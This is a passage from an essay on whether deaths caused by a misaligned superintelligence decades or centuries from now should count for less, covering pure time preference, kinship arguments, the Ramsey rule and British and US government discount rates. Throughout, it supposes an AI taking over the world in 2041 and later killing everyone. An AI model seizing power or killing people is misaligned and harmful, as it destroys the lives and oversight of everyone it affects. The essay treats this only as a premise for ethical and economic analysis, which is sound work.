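Economists often defend a positive δ with the argument from excessive sacrifice, which holds that a zero rate would require people today to give up too much. If an investment will yield a small benefit every year for ever, and all years count equally, almost any sacrifice today seems worth making. Mogensen cites a calculation by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which a society with an endless future and no pure time preference should save at least two-thirds of its income. Arrow found this an unacceptable strain on the people alive now.

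The figure also depends on η (eta), which measures how quickly extra goods lose value as people get richer. In a simple growth model with a constant return on investment, the best saving rate when δ is zero is 1/η, so people should save two-thirds of their income if η is 1.5 and one-third if η is 3. A society could therefore avoid extreme saving without caring less about later people, by giving less weight to gains that go to the rich.

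Parfit replies that if no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount, we should build that limit directly into the decision. Suppose a government can prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one later, at the same cost. The sacrifice is identical, so a limit on sacrifice gives no reason to prevent the minor one instead, but a discount rate might. Arrow's problem also concerns how much people must give to their descendants. Someone can refuse to save two-thirds of their income for their descendants and still think it very wrong to kill them.

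A zero discount rate has a more technical problem if the future is endless. If each of infinitely many generations has 1 unit of wellbeing, the total is infinite. If each has 2 units, the total is still infinite, so we can't use the totals to show that the second future is better. If each generation counts 1% less than the one before it, the totals are 100 and 200, which we can compare.

In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans asked what a reasonable ranking of endless futures would look like. He required, among other things, that tiny changes in people's circumstances should not cause jumps in the ranking, and that the ranking of two futures with the same first period should stay the same if that period is removed and everything else moves forward. He proved that any ranking that meets his conditions must show some impatience. In the most familiar version of the result, the value of a future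 is

u1 + βu2 + β²u3 + ...

where u1 is the wellbeing of the first period, u2 that of the second, and so on, and β (beta) is a number between 0 and 1.

Peter Diamond, another economist, found a more direct conflict in 1965. He showed that no complete ranking of endless futures can satisfy three conditions that each seem reasonable. The first is that a future is better than another if it is better for at least one generation and worse for none. The second is that a future stays equally good if two generations swap their levels of wellbeing. The third is that if a series of equally good futures gets closer and closer to some other future, that future is equally good too.

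To see why, suppose that wellbeing runs from 0 to 1, that the first generation has 0, and that every fraction up to 1 is the level of some later generation. A hundred of these later generations are at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. If the first generation rises to 1 and each of those hundred falls by 0.01, the same levels are just rearranged among the generations, so the new future is as good as the old one. The same holds with a million later generations and steps of a millionth, where the first generation still rises from 0 to 1 and nobody else loses more than a millionth. As the steps shrink, these futures approach one in which the first generation has 1 and nobody has lost anything. The third condition implies that this future is only as good as the original, but the first condition implies that it is better.

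The contradiction doesn't arise in a finite history. The hundred losses of 0.01 add up to exactly what the first generation gained, and the sequence of smaller and smaller steps ends. Scenarios A, B and C all end in extinction, so each contains a finite number of people, and we can compare them using a δ of zero. A future without a takeover is probably finite too, because humanity will still die out eventually.

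Someone who believes in an endless future could still give up one of Diamond's conditions, or accept that some futures cannot be ranked. These results also don't show how large δ should be. A δ of 0.0001% a year would meet Koopmans's requirement and reduce the weight of a death 300 years later by only 0.03%.

### Owing more to people who are closer in time

The remaining argument on Parfit's list, from special relations, has the best modern defence. Most people think parents may care more about their own children than about strangers. The next generation is made up of the present generation's children, the one after that of its grandchildren, and so on, with each more distantly related to the present generation than the last. Mogensen calls a discount based on this decreasing relatedness "discounting for kinship".

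Giving some people more weight because of a relationship with them avoids Caney's objection, since it doesn't imply that everyone else has a lower moral status. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but doesn't think other people have a lower moral status. In the same way, people could give their great-great-grandchildren less weight without thinking that those descendants matter less in themselves.

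Mogensen's argument doesn't show that later harm is less bad, because it concerns what people have reason to do. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, distinguishes which outcomes are better from what a particular person ought to do. A father who saves his drowning son before a stranger's son needn't think that the stranger's son would be a smaller loss. Likewise, somebody could accept discounting for kinship and still think that the deaths in scenario C are exactly as bad as those in scenario A.

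Discounting for kinship also cannot continue at a constant rate forever. Parfit pointed out that it gives relatives extra weight, and that even the most remote descendant should not count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen accepts this and considers a δ of 1.5%, which over 500 years would make one present person count for as much as 1,710 remote descendants. Anyone who accepts that rate must be willing to put one member of their own group before 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that a descendant's weight should never fall below about 1/500 of a present person's. Even at that minimum, eight billion deaths in 2341 would count for as much as 16 million deaths in the present generation.

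A discount that levels off can lead later generations to reverse earlier decisions. People today might decide to prevent a large harm in 500 years instead of a smaller one in 450, and their successors might choose the opposite when the smaller harm is near. Mogensen doesn't think this is irrational, because the later decision-makers are different people with different children. He also thinks that most of this partiality is optional. Parents are allowed to buy their child an expensive present when the money could have helped children in extreme poverty, but they can also buy a cheap present and give the rest away.

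Lloyd goes further and argues that closeness in time itself strengthens some duties, regardless of how the people involved are related. In his central example, a woman will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two missiles. One is set to destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other a town of 6,000 people in seventy years. She can deactivate only one. Many of the people Lloyd has asked think she should save the smaller town.

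That judgement supports only a small discount. A rate of just over 0.26% a year is enough to favour the 5,000. The judgement may also depend on doubts about whether the missile would still strike after seventy years, which the example is supposed to exclude. Lloyd does answer Ramsey's charge of weak imagination. People may picture their own old age less vividly than their present, but 6,000 strangers in seventy years are no harder to picture than 5,000 strangers today, if the towns are otherwise alike. He also cites a survey in which people who were more impatient about their own affairs were less inclined to discount the future of society.

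Lloyd explains why closeness in time matters by looking at the events that a person can still influence. The woman in the bunker and the people in the first town can still influence nearly all the same events. The people in the second town, seventy years later, can do nothing about the seventy years that have passed. Lloyd suggests that the woman shares a moral burden with the first group that she doesn't share with the second, and that this strengthens her duties to them, much as friendship would. Lloyd can also reply to Parfit, who observed that nobody discounts harm for distance in space. Two people who die at the same moment in different places share equally many of these events with her, so on this account distance in space makes no difference.

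It is hard to see why this shared burden should matter much. The woman may never meet anyone in either town. Lloyd admits that he doesn't yet know how to define the degree of overlap. Mogensen considers a related idea, solidarity between people who live through the same historical moment, and thinks any duties it creates must be very weak. Lloyd's argument also doesn't apply to victims who have no moral duties, such as babies, so it gives no reason to discount the killing of a baby in 2341.

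Lloyd agrees that the discount has to level off, because otherwise it would eventually be right to save one person today instead of a billion people in the distant future. But he thinks the minimum weight on future lives might be somewhat below 1/500. In that case, he argues, a donor might do better to give to a malaria charity than to reduce the risk of human extinction, even if reducing the risk adds 500 times as many expected lives. Most of those lives would be new ones that the donation makes possible, so it is a separate question whether people may give equally little weight to killing somebody in the distant future.

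### Favouring relatives and harming strangers

Parfit objects mainly that the argument from special relations doesn't cover grave harm. He imagines that the American government plans to resume atmospheric nuclear tests whose fallout will kill several people. If the government may put its own citizens first, perhaps it should move the tests to the Indian Ocean, so that the fallout kills foreigners instead. Parfit finds it plausible that the victims' nationality makes no moral difference here, and that the same is true of harm to remote successors. In his 1981 version, he says more bluntly that special relations make no difference at all when people's acts may inflict severe harm.

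A mother may pay for her daughter's piano lessons with money that could have saved a stranger's life. She may not kill the stranger to pay for the lessons, and most people think she may not kill him even to save her daughter. Being a parent gives her more freedom in deciding whom to help with her own money, but no right to take someone else's life. Similarly, kinship may be a good excuse for people today to spend their taxes on their own hospitals and leave the people of 2341 to build theirs, but it would be a poor excuse for burying something that will poison those people.

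Mogensen disagrees with Parfit and thinks relationships do affect the morality of inflicting grave harm. In a well-known thought experiment, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Many people think the bystander may turn it. But if the person on the side track is the bystander's own child, the reasons against turning it are much stronger, and turning it may even be wrong. Mogensen adds that large policies change who is born, so on some views they don't harm the people who live centuries later.

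The trolley case shows that being a parent adds a reason against killing one's own child, but not that killing someone is easier to justify because he is a stranger. Parfit's example concerns the second claim, so both men could be right. If the government had to hold the tests and could only choose where, its ties to its citizens might justify holding them abroad. But if it is deciding whether to hold the tests at all, those ties don't weaken the objection that foreigners would die.

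The same is true of deaths at different times. If an AI were certain to kill one generation and people could only choose which, kinship might be a reason to choose scenario C over scenario A. But developers who are considering building the AI can also choose not to build it. They cannot justify the deaths in scenario C by saying that the victims are distant relatives, any more than they could justify killing strangers today.

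Lloyd disagrees with at least part of this. He argues that friendship strengthens the duty not to harm as well as the duty to help, since sacrificing a friend takes a greater benefit to others to justify than sacrificing a stranger. This is the trolley case again, and it shows only that friends have extra protection. But Lloyd also reports that some people would discount killing more steeply than failing to save. They think it permissible to do something that kills one stranger in fifty years to save some number of others then, even if saving the same number today would not justify killing a stranger today. If they are right, delay weakens even the duty not to kill. Lloyd leaves the question open, and his only evidence for this view is what some people have told him in conversation, which is weak support.

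### Does building a dangerous AI inflict harm?

If kinship can reduce how much help people owe later generations but cannot excuse harming them, it matters whether a developer harms them or only fails to help. A company that builds a misaligned superintelligence creates the thing that kills people, so it is more like someone who leaves glass in the wood than a passer-by who sees the glass and doesn't pick it up. Lloyd treats greenhouse gases in the same way, since someone who emits them places a burden on later people and does not just decline to help them.

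The comparison with glass isn't perfect, because an AI can make decisions, and people usually bear less responsibility for harm caused by somebody else's free choice. But a developer has less of an excuse than a teacher whose former pupil commits a murder, because the developer trains the system, gives it power and can refuse to release it. A person who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is similarly responsible for the harm it does.

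A developer might also say that it only creates a risk, as drivers do, and few people think that driving is wrong. But drivers impose small risks on one another, and most of them benefit from being allowed to drive. The people of 2341 have no say in the decision, and a risk to everyone alive is much larger than any risk a careful driver imposes. Whether imposing it is wrong depends on its probability and on what people gain from the system, not on when the deaths would happen.

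Another excuse is that a rival would have built the system anyway. If so, one company's restraint might have saved nobody. But that company's system would still have done the killing, and most people would not excuse a hired killer who said that somebody else would have taken the job. The excuse is also weaker if each company uses it to justify a race that none would otherwise have joined.

The distinction is less clear when people lose control through many small steps, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. Thousands of firms each replace some workers with AI, and no single decision causes the final loss of control. Each firm's position is closer to that of a person who emits a little carbon dioxide. Citizens who don't press for regulation fail to prevent harm, as do governments that could have stopped a developer but didn't. They may be justified in favoring their own generation more, as long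 as they give later people whatever minimum weight those people should have. A government that pays for or orders the system is in a different position because it helps create the danger.

Mogensen suggests that risks from AI, like climate change, may need decisions by the world community as a whole, which would change how kinship applies. He imagines three people drowning: one mother's son, another mother's daughter, and a stranger. The mothers can save two of them, but only by working together. Together, they have most reason to save their two children, although neither has any special reason to save the other's child. Similarly, present humanity as a whole might have reason to favour the next generation over later ones, since all future people will be its descendants.

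A company deciding alone cannot use that reason. Nearly all the people its system might kill are strangers to its staff, whether they die in 2041 or in 2341. Mogensen accepts that kinship gives nobody a reason to favour earlier strangers over later ones, so the company has almost no basis for discounting the later deaths, even if the world as a whole would have one.

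## How much does discounting shrink a catastrophe decades or centuries away?

Governments discount future costs and benefits when they decide whether to build a railway or limit a pollutant. A government that discounted deaths in the same way would give those in scenarios B and C less weight than those in scenario A. The difference depends on the discount rate, and official rates are high mainly because they allow for economic growth as well as for δ. The weight given to later deaths therefore depends heavily on whether growth should affect how much a death counts.

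### The Ramsey rule

Economists often build a discount rate from a formula that they owe to Frank Ramsey, the same man who called pure time preference indefensible:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate on consumption (the goods and services people use), g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and δ and η mean the same as before. In words, people should discount later goods at their rate of pure time preference plus η times the growth rate.

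To derive the rule, suppose that a society can give up k units of consumption today and get one extra unit in t years. Greaves asks how large k can be before the exchange makes things worse. Let u'(c) be the wellbeing that one more unit adds for people who already consume c. The sacrifice costs k × u'(c0), where c0 is consumption today. The extra unit later adds u'(ct), where ct is consumption in t years, and pure time preference multiplies this by e^(-δt). The loss and the gain are equal when

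k = e^(-δt) × u'(ct) / u'(c0)

Economists usually assume that u'(c) = c^(-η). If consumption doubles, an extra unit is then worth half as much when η is 1 and a quarter as much when η is 2. If consumption grows at a steady rate g, the ratio u'(ct)/u'(c0) is e^(-ηgt), so

k = e^(-δt) × e^(-ηgt) = e^(-(δ + ηg)t)

This is the ordinary discounting formula, with r equal to δ + ηg.

If δ is 0.5%, η is 1 and g is 2%, then r is 2.5%. In 35 years people will consume about twice as much as they do now, so an extra pound will do them half as much good. Pure time preference reduces its weight by another 16%. A pound in 35 years therefore has a weight of about 0.42.

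The growth rate g is a forecast. η is partly a fact about how much people enjoy extra money and partly a judgement about fairness between rich and poor. Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend an η of 1.25 in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which the British finance ministry commissioned. At that value, an extra pound for one person counts about 2.4 times as much as an extra pound for someone with twice the income. The growth term is negative if people in fifty years are poorer than people today. An extra loaf of bread would then do them more good than it would do us, so the rule gives it more weight.

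The derivation assumes a small change to an economy whose future growth is already fixed. It also assumes that everyone alive at a given time consumes the same amount, a simplification that Greaves considers far from harmless. Neither assumption fits a superintelligence very well.

### Stern and Nordhaus on climate change

The best-known dispute about these numbers concerns climate policy. In 2006 a review for the British government, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, concluded that the world should immediately start spending about 1% of its output on cutting emissions. The Yale economist William Nordhaus also favoured a carbon tax, but a much lower one than Stern did. Greaves attributes their disagreement about how much action is worth its cost almost entirely to their different discount rates.

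| | δ | η | g | r | Weight of a dollar in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.25 |
| Nordhaus | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | 0.007 |

Suppose a storm surge will do $1 trillion of damage in 100 years unless somebody builds a sea wall now. Preventing that damage is worth about $247 billion today at Stern's discount rate and $6.7 billion at Nordhaus's. If the wall costs $50 billion, it is worth building at Stern's rate but not at Nordhaus's, even if the two economists agree about the storm.

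Critics of the review concentrated on Stern's low δ, which accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between his rate and Nordhaus's. If Nordhaus had used Stern's δ, his rate would still have been 4.1%. The other 2.7 points come from η and g, because Nordhaus expected faster growth and gave less weight to the extra income of richer people. An official French report of 2005 set δ at zero, η at 2 and g at 2%, and still arrived at 4% for effects in the first thirty years.

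Somebody can therefore discount money at a high rate without thinking that later people matter less. Nordhaus's figures mostly reflect the view that people today shouldn't make large sacrifices for descendants who will be much better off. That view is reasonable for the cost of a damaged harbour but much harder to defend for the descendants' deaths.

### Eight billion deaths at four rates

The table applies four discount rates to the eight billion deaths in the scenarios. Stern used 0.1% for δ, and Britain used a separate rate of 1.5% for health before it revised its rules in 2026. The US government uses both 3% and 7%.

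| Discount rate | 10 years away | 50 years away | 100 years away | 500 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.9 billion | 7.6 billion | 7.2 billion | 4.9 billion |
| 1.5% | 6.9 billion | 3.8 billion | 1.8 billion | 4.4 million |
| 3% | 5.9 billion | 1.8 billion | 400 million | 2,400 |
| 7% | 4.0 billion | 240 million | 7 million | 0.000005 |

The figures use the formula e^(-rt). Governments usually divide by (1 + r)^t instead, which gives slightly larger numbers. At 3%, the figure after 100 years is 416 million instead of 398 million.

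Discounting lives at ordinary rates doesn't come close to making a catastrophe fifty years away small enough to ignore. Even at 7% a year, the deaths in scenario B count the same as 240 million deaths at the time of the takeover, which is about three times the death toll of the Second World War. At 3%, they count the same as 1.8 billion. If there is only a 1% chance that the deaths will happen, the expected loss at 3% is still equivalent to 18 million deaths at the time of the takeover.

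Over centuries, the same rates remove nearly all the weight given to future deaths. In scenario C, with its 300-year delay, eight billion deaths count as 89 million at 1.5%, about 990,000 at 3% and six at 7%. A government that used 7% for lives would therefore choose to prevent a coach crash that kills seven people in the year of the takeover over preventing those eight billion deaths. At 3%, eight billion deaths count as less than one once they are about 760 years away.

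Discounting at 7% a year instead of 3% shrinks the present value of a harm ten years away by a third, and that of a harm 300 years away by a factor of more than 160,000. Anyone who relies on one of these rates to call extinction in 2341 a minor matter therefore needs a very good reason for choosing that rate.

### Goods and lives

The growth term in the Ramsey rule makes sense for goods, because somebody who already owns three coats gains little from a fourth. That reasoning doesn't apply to death, which takes away everything a person would have enjoyed. A richer person loses at least as much as a poorer one, and more if wealth makes life better.

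For deaths, the rule should therefore reduce to r = δ unless there is a separate reason to keep the rest. This removes most of the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus. At their full rates, eight billion deaths in 100 years would count as about 2 billion deaths today for Stern and 54 million for Nordhaus. Using only their values of δ, the figures are 7.2 billion and 2.9 billion. They would still disagree about whether δ should be nearly zero, but the catastrophe would remain large under either value.

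The British government accepted this reasoning for years. Freeman and Groom explain that its general discount rate of 3.5% consisted of 0.5% for δ, 2% for growth and 1% for catastrophic risk. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, describes the 1% as an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out. For health, the government dropped the 2% for growth, leaving 1.5%.

Another method is to convert lives into money and then discount the money. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not what a particular person would accept in exchange for dying.

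Richer people pay more for safety, because the money they give up matters less to them. The money value of a life therefore rises as the economy grows, and this offsets the growth term. To see how, let W be the wellbeing that a person loses by dying. The money value of the life in year t is W divided by the wellbeing that one more dollar would bring:

v(t) = W / u'(ct)

Multiplying this by the Ramsey discount factor gives

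v(t) × e^(-δt) × u'(ct) / u'(c0) = e^(-δt) × W / u'(c0) = e^(-δt) × v(0)

The term u'(ct) cancels, which removes the growth rate. Apart from pure time preference, a life in year t is therefore worth the same as a life today, or more if wealth also raises W.

Freeman and Groom use this equivalence to recommend that the Treasury stop using a separate rate for health, put a money value on health in each year, and discount that value like everything else. If the value of health rises by 2% a year, a 3.5% rate on money leaves a 1.5% rate on health, as before, and a 3% rate leaves 1%. They add that the government should work out how strongly the value of health responds to income, since 2% is only an acceptable default. If people's spending on safety rises more slowly than the theory implies, part of the growth term will remain in the rate on health.

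It is a mistake to adjust only the discount rate or only the money value of a life for changes in income. An analyst who holds the value of a life at today's $10 million but discounts it at a rate that includes growth is assuming that future people will be richer without valuing their lives accordingly. If a misaligned AI left people destitute, an analyst could make the opposite mistake by lowering the value of a life without adjusting the discount rate. Destitute people can pay almost nothing for safety, so the money value of their lives would be tiny. But g would also be negative, which raises the weight of each dollar, and the two effects would again cancel.

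Whether governments should put a price on lives at all makes little difference to this question. Someone who counts deaths directly should discount them only at δ, and someone who prices them consistently should reach nearly the same result.

### What happens at 30% growth

With growth of 1% or 2% a year, discounting lives as if they were goods takes decades to have a large effect. A superintelligence could make the error far larger by speeding up growth. Growiec and Prettner consider growth of 30% a year after a takeover. With η at 1 and δ at 0.5%, the Ramsey rule then gives a discount rate of 30.5%.

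Applied to lives, that rate would make eight billion deaths count as 379 million after ten years and about 1,900 after fifty. If η were 1.5, scenario B would count as roughly one death.

Suppose two AIs each take over in 2041 and kill everyone in 2091. One keeps living standards as they are, and the other makes people 30% richer every year until it kills them. If the discount rate includes economic growth, the first AI's killings count as 6.2 billion deaths and the second's as 1,900. But the second AI's victims lose at least as much as the first's, and very probably more, so killing them can't be three million times less serious.

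The money method gives a sensible answer here if the value of a life grows in proportion to income. After fifty years of 30% growth, people would be about 3.3 million times richer, so a value of $10 million would become about $33 trillion. Discounting that at 30.5% for fifty years gives $7.8 million, and the $2.2 million reduction comes entirely from pure time preference. The calculation needs the $33 trillion figure because the discount rate includes 30% for growth, but the figure is not a forecast of what people would pay.

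Even for goods, 30% may be the wrong value for g, because g in the Ramsey rule is the growth rate of what people consume. In the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, total output might grow by 30% a year while human consumption grew by only 2%, so g would be 2%. Average consumption growth could also mislead, because the owners of a few companies might receive nearly all of the increase.

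The rule also works only for small changes, so it doesn't apply to the death of everyone. After extinction there would be no consumption to grow and nobody to receive an extra dollar. Freeman and Groom think a standard discount rate is also unsuitable for large public projects, some of which may alter the economy's growth rate. They recommend what they call explicit welfare analysis instead. For a takeover, an analyst would estimate how well people would live in each year with and without it, and compare the totals. Growth would still affect the result by changing how good the lost years would have been, but it would not make the deaths themselves count for less.

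### The case for discounting lives anyway

Many economists still discount lives at the same rate as money. Their main argument is that the money used to save lives has an opportunity cost.

Suppose a programme would cost $10 million today and save one person in fifty years. If the government invested the $10 million at 3% instead, it would have about $45 million by then. At $10 million per life, it could save four people. Somebody who gave a life in fifty years the same value as a life today might choose the programme, and three more people would die as a result. Discounting the later life at 3% avoids this mistake.

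A related argument is that a government that discounts costs but not lives would postpone life-saving programmes forever. Suppose a vaccination programme costs $10 million whenever it starts and always saves ten people. At a 3% discount rate, postponing it by fifty years reduces the cost to $2.2 million in today's terms, and postponing it by a hundred years reduces the cost to $500,000. Since the programme saves ten people in every case, waiting longer always looks better.

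American guidance from 2003 relies on both arguments. It accepts that nobody can put lives in a bank, but argues that a government can invest the resources that would have saved them. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion from November 2026, the consultant Hayden Holmes is less comfortable with treating health like money. Holmes argues that people can't save or trade health, and that many would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier later in life, which is the opposite of what a positive discount rate suggests.

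The investment argument is good, but it concerns the best use of $10 million. If the price of a life-saving drug halved, a government could save twice as many people with the same budget, but the disease would be just as bad. Similarly, the chance to save four people later instead of one now is a reason to invest the money, but it doesn't make anybody's death in fifty years a smaller loss.

The argument also assumes that the price of saving a life stays the same, but it may rise, since nurses' wages tend to rise with everyone else's. If the price rises by 2% a year, saving one person will cost $27 million in fifty years, and the $45 million will save fewer than two people. This justifies a discount rate of about 1%, the difference between the return on the investment and the rise in the price.

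A higher return elsewhere is a reason to reject a safety project only if the money would actually go to the alternative. Greaves separates two comparisons that people often confuse, one between a project and consuming the money now, and the other between the project and a different investment. Suppose the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 2%, a safety project returns 3%, and another project returns 5%. The safety project is then worse than the other project but still better than consumption. Greaves cites Bjørn Lomborg, who argued against measures to limit climate change because unfunded development projects in poor countries offered higher returns. Those returns are a reason to fund the development projects, but they don't justify neglecting climate change if those projects will stay unfunded.

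For a misaligned superintelligence, the most serious difficulty is the point of no return. In scenario B, $10 million invested at 3% in 2036 would grow to $52 million by 2091, but no amount of money could save anybody after 2041. Investing the money for four years and spending it in 2040 would add about 13%, a small gain that might not be worth the risk of starting late. The point of no return also removes the puzzle about endless postponement, since a government that postpones its safety programme beyond 2041 saves nobody.

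Before that date, opportunity costs matter as they do for any other danger. A million dollars spent on AI safety can't also buy malaria nets, and if the nets would save more people, that is a reason to buy nets. This comparison counts everyone's death equally, so it doesn't require discounting deaths in 2091.

### What governments prescribe

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) is the manual that British government departments must follow when they propose significant public spending. The Treasury revised its approach to discounting on 28 October 2026. The University of York (2026) reports that the government cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3% after a review led by its economist Mark Freeman with Ben Groom of Exeter. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and promised to reconsider the rate every five years.

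The old rate dated from 2003 and assumed 2% growth, based on the years 1949 to 1999. Freeman and Groom recommended 1.5% for growth, kept δ at 0.5% and raised η to 1.25. They then subtracted 0.5 percentage points because the risk of a severe economic disaster makes saving more valuable, which gave 1.875%. They rounded this up to 2%, which is also close to what long-dated British government bonds pay after inflation, and added 1 percentage point because the benefits of most public projects rise and fall with the economy.

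In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget sets the discount rates for evaluating regulations in Circular A-4. The 2003 version has agencies do their calculations twice, at 3% and at 7%. The 3% rate represents the rate at which people exchange present for future consumption, and the 7% rate represents the pre-tax return on private investment. In November 2023, the Biden administration replaced both with a rate of 2%, and lower rates for the distant future. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Office to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 version.

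| | Main rate | Health and lives | Long horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain before October 2026 | 3.5% | 1.5% | Lower after 30 years |
| Freeman and Groom's recommendations | 3%, which the government has adopted | 3%, with the value of health rising each year | 2.5% for years 31 to 75, 2.25% for years 76 to 125, then no standard rate |
| US Circular A-4 (2003) | 3% and 7% | Same as for money | Agencies may add a calculation at a lower rate |

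British public bodies have not all discounted health at the same rate. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for, has discounted both costs and health effects at 3.5% a year. Maloney and Afentou, in *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate*, note that NICE allows 1.5% only in exceptional cases, such as treatments that might cure a disease. Two public bodies could therefore have given the same eight billion deaths in fifty years a weight of 3.8 billion at 1.5% or 1.4 billion at 3.5%.

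Freeman and Groom also propose a lower discount rate for projects that protect society in its worst moments, such as pandemic preparations. This special rate would start at 1.5% and fall to 1% after thirty years. For a government deciding in 2026, the deaths in scenario B are 65 years away. Without an adjustment for the rising value of life, they would count as about 1.4 billion deaths at the recommended standard rates and 3.6 billion at the special ones. A programme to prevent an AI takeover looks like a good candidate for the special rate, but a takeover could happen during a boom, when the usual reason for the lower rate would not apply.

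Combining the special rate with a value of life that rises by 2% a year makes deaths in 2091 count for about 1.6 times as much as deaths today. But the two numbers are inconsistent, because the low rate is based on the benefits arriving when society is doing badly, while the rising value is based on people becoming steadily richer. An analyst should decide which of these futures the victims will live in and base both numbers on it.

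Scenario C lies beyond the recommended schedule because its deaths are 315 years away. At that distance, a small error in the rate changes the result greatly. Eight billion deaths count as 15 million at 2% and 630,000 at 3%, and no economist can estimate a rate for the next three centuries to within a percentage point. Freeman and Groom recommend explicit welfare analysis for anything more than 125 years ahead. For projects that affect several generations, they would also have departments publish undiscounted figures for each year, which for scenario C would show eight billion deaths in 2341, so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately.

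## Should later harm count for less because humanity may not survive that long anyway?

In scenario C, a misaligned AI kills eight billion people in 2341. If a pandemic or an asteroid wipes out humanity in 2200, those killings will never happen, and efforts to prevent them will have saved no lives. The chance of earlier extinction from another cause is therefore a reason to give later harm less weight.

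People who reject pure time preference can still discount later harm for the chance of extinction, because that chance affects how likely the deaths are, not how bad they would be. Brody and Hughston (2018), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, describe a school of thought from Ramsey to Stern that allows little or no discounting of later wellbeing except for the chance that a calamity prevents it. Stern's 0.1% rate, as Rendall explains in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, stood for the yearly chance of human extinction. A positive δ therefore does not always mean that someone cares less about later people. The philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo, who defends a positive rate for decisions under risk, considers "pure rate of time preference" a misleading name for δ.

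"Calamity" can cover too much, however. Brody and Hughston's examples include a political decision to abandon a project, which would kill nobody. They would include all such risks in the estimate of what the project will achieve, not in the discount rate. The distinction between calamity and extinction matters because if HM Treasury's old allowance of 1% a year for catastrophic risk were read as a chance of extinction, humanity would have only a 5% chance of lasting another 300 years.

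### From a yearly risk to a discount

Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, calculates the value of the future by multiplying four things for each moment and adding up the results: the chance S(t) that humanity survives until then, the weight d(t) for pure time preference, the number of people, and how well they live. Suppose that there is no pure time preference, so d(t) is always 1, and that each year of human life on Earth has the same value v. If the hazard rate is a constant h, then S(t) is e^(-ht), and the expected value of the whole future is

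∫ v e^(-ht) dt, from t = 0 to infinity, = v/h

With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the future is worth 1,000 years of human life at the present population and standard of living. Now suppose that an AI will kill everyone at date T, if anybody is still there. This removes every year after T, so the loss as seen from today is

∫ v e^(-ht) dt, from t = T to infinity, = (v/h) × e^(-hT)

The factor e^(-hT) is the chance that humanity survives to T. The other factor, v/h, is what humanity would lose at that point. It doesn't depend on T, because with a constant hazard the people of 2341 can expect as long a future as the people of 2041. Later harm is therefore discounted only because humanity may not survive until then.

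In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. If the same risk applied to every century and every such catastrophe meant extinction, h would be about 0.18% a year, and a harm 100 years away would keep about 83% of its weight. The table compares this with Stern's rate and with the view of the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, reported by Rendall, that Stern's rate is at least ten times too high.

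| | Yearly hazard | Weight after 50 years | After 100 years | After 300 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's one in six per century | 0.18% | 91% | 83% | 58% | 40% |
| Stern | 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| Ng (upper limit) | 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

Even at the highest of these rates, the eight billion deaths in scenario C count as 4.6 billion at the time of the takeover. At 3% a year, an ordinary rate for money, they would count as fewer than a million. Forecasters' estimates also support a small discount. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a forecasting tournament in which one group put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and the other at 6%. If those risks continued at the same pace, a harm 300 years away would keep about 96% of its weight under the first estimate and 79% under the second.

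Ord's figure probably makes the discount too large. It includes catastrophes that leave people alive, such as a permanent dictatorship, and an AI could still kill those people later. Rendall makes a similar point about nuclear war, which might destroy civilisation but would probably leave survivors. When we count the victims of a later attack, h should therefore include only the risk of extinction. Ord also did not predict one-in-six odds for every century. He hopes that people will bring the risk down and keep it low, a state he calls existential security.

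This discount is also little comfort. A government that made nuclear war more likely would reduce the expected number of people killed by AI in 2341, but only by making people more likely to die in a nuclear war instead.

### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Ord's one-in-six estimate includes a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI. *The Precipice Revisited* lists that figure separately, alongside 1 in 30 for pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Using the full one in six to discount an AI catastrophe therefore gives it less weight partly because AI might kill everyone.

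Suppose that AI is the only danger humanity faces, and that it will certainly kill everyone in 2341 unless somebody prevents it. Nothing else can end humanity first, so the right discount is zero. If an analyst used a general forecast of extinction as h, the forecast would be high because it includes the deaths in 2341, and the analyst would wrongly give those deaths less weight.

To avoid this, the analyst has to remove the AI risk from h. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each one. Dividing 5/6 by 9/10 gives humanity about a 93% chance of surviving the century's other dangers. A harm 100 years away then keeps 93% of its weight instead of 83%, and a harm 300 years away keeps 79% instead of 58%.

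For some questions, only part of the AI risk should be excluded. Someone deciding whether to release a particular system should exclude that system's risk but include the risk from competing systems, since a rival's AI might kill everyone first. Scenario C is more complicated because an AI runs the world from 2041. An AI that needs power stations and chip factories has good reason to prevent a nuclear war, so the other dangers might almost disappear, and the deaths of 2341 would then keep nearly all their weight. The AI could also make those dangers worse, as in Growiec and Prettner's scenario where economic growth raises the yearly risk of extinction. Either way, today's forecasts are a poor guide to h after a takeover.

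### Does a dangerous world make prevention less worthwhile?

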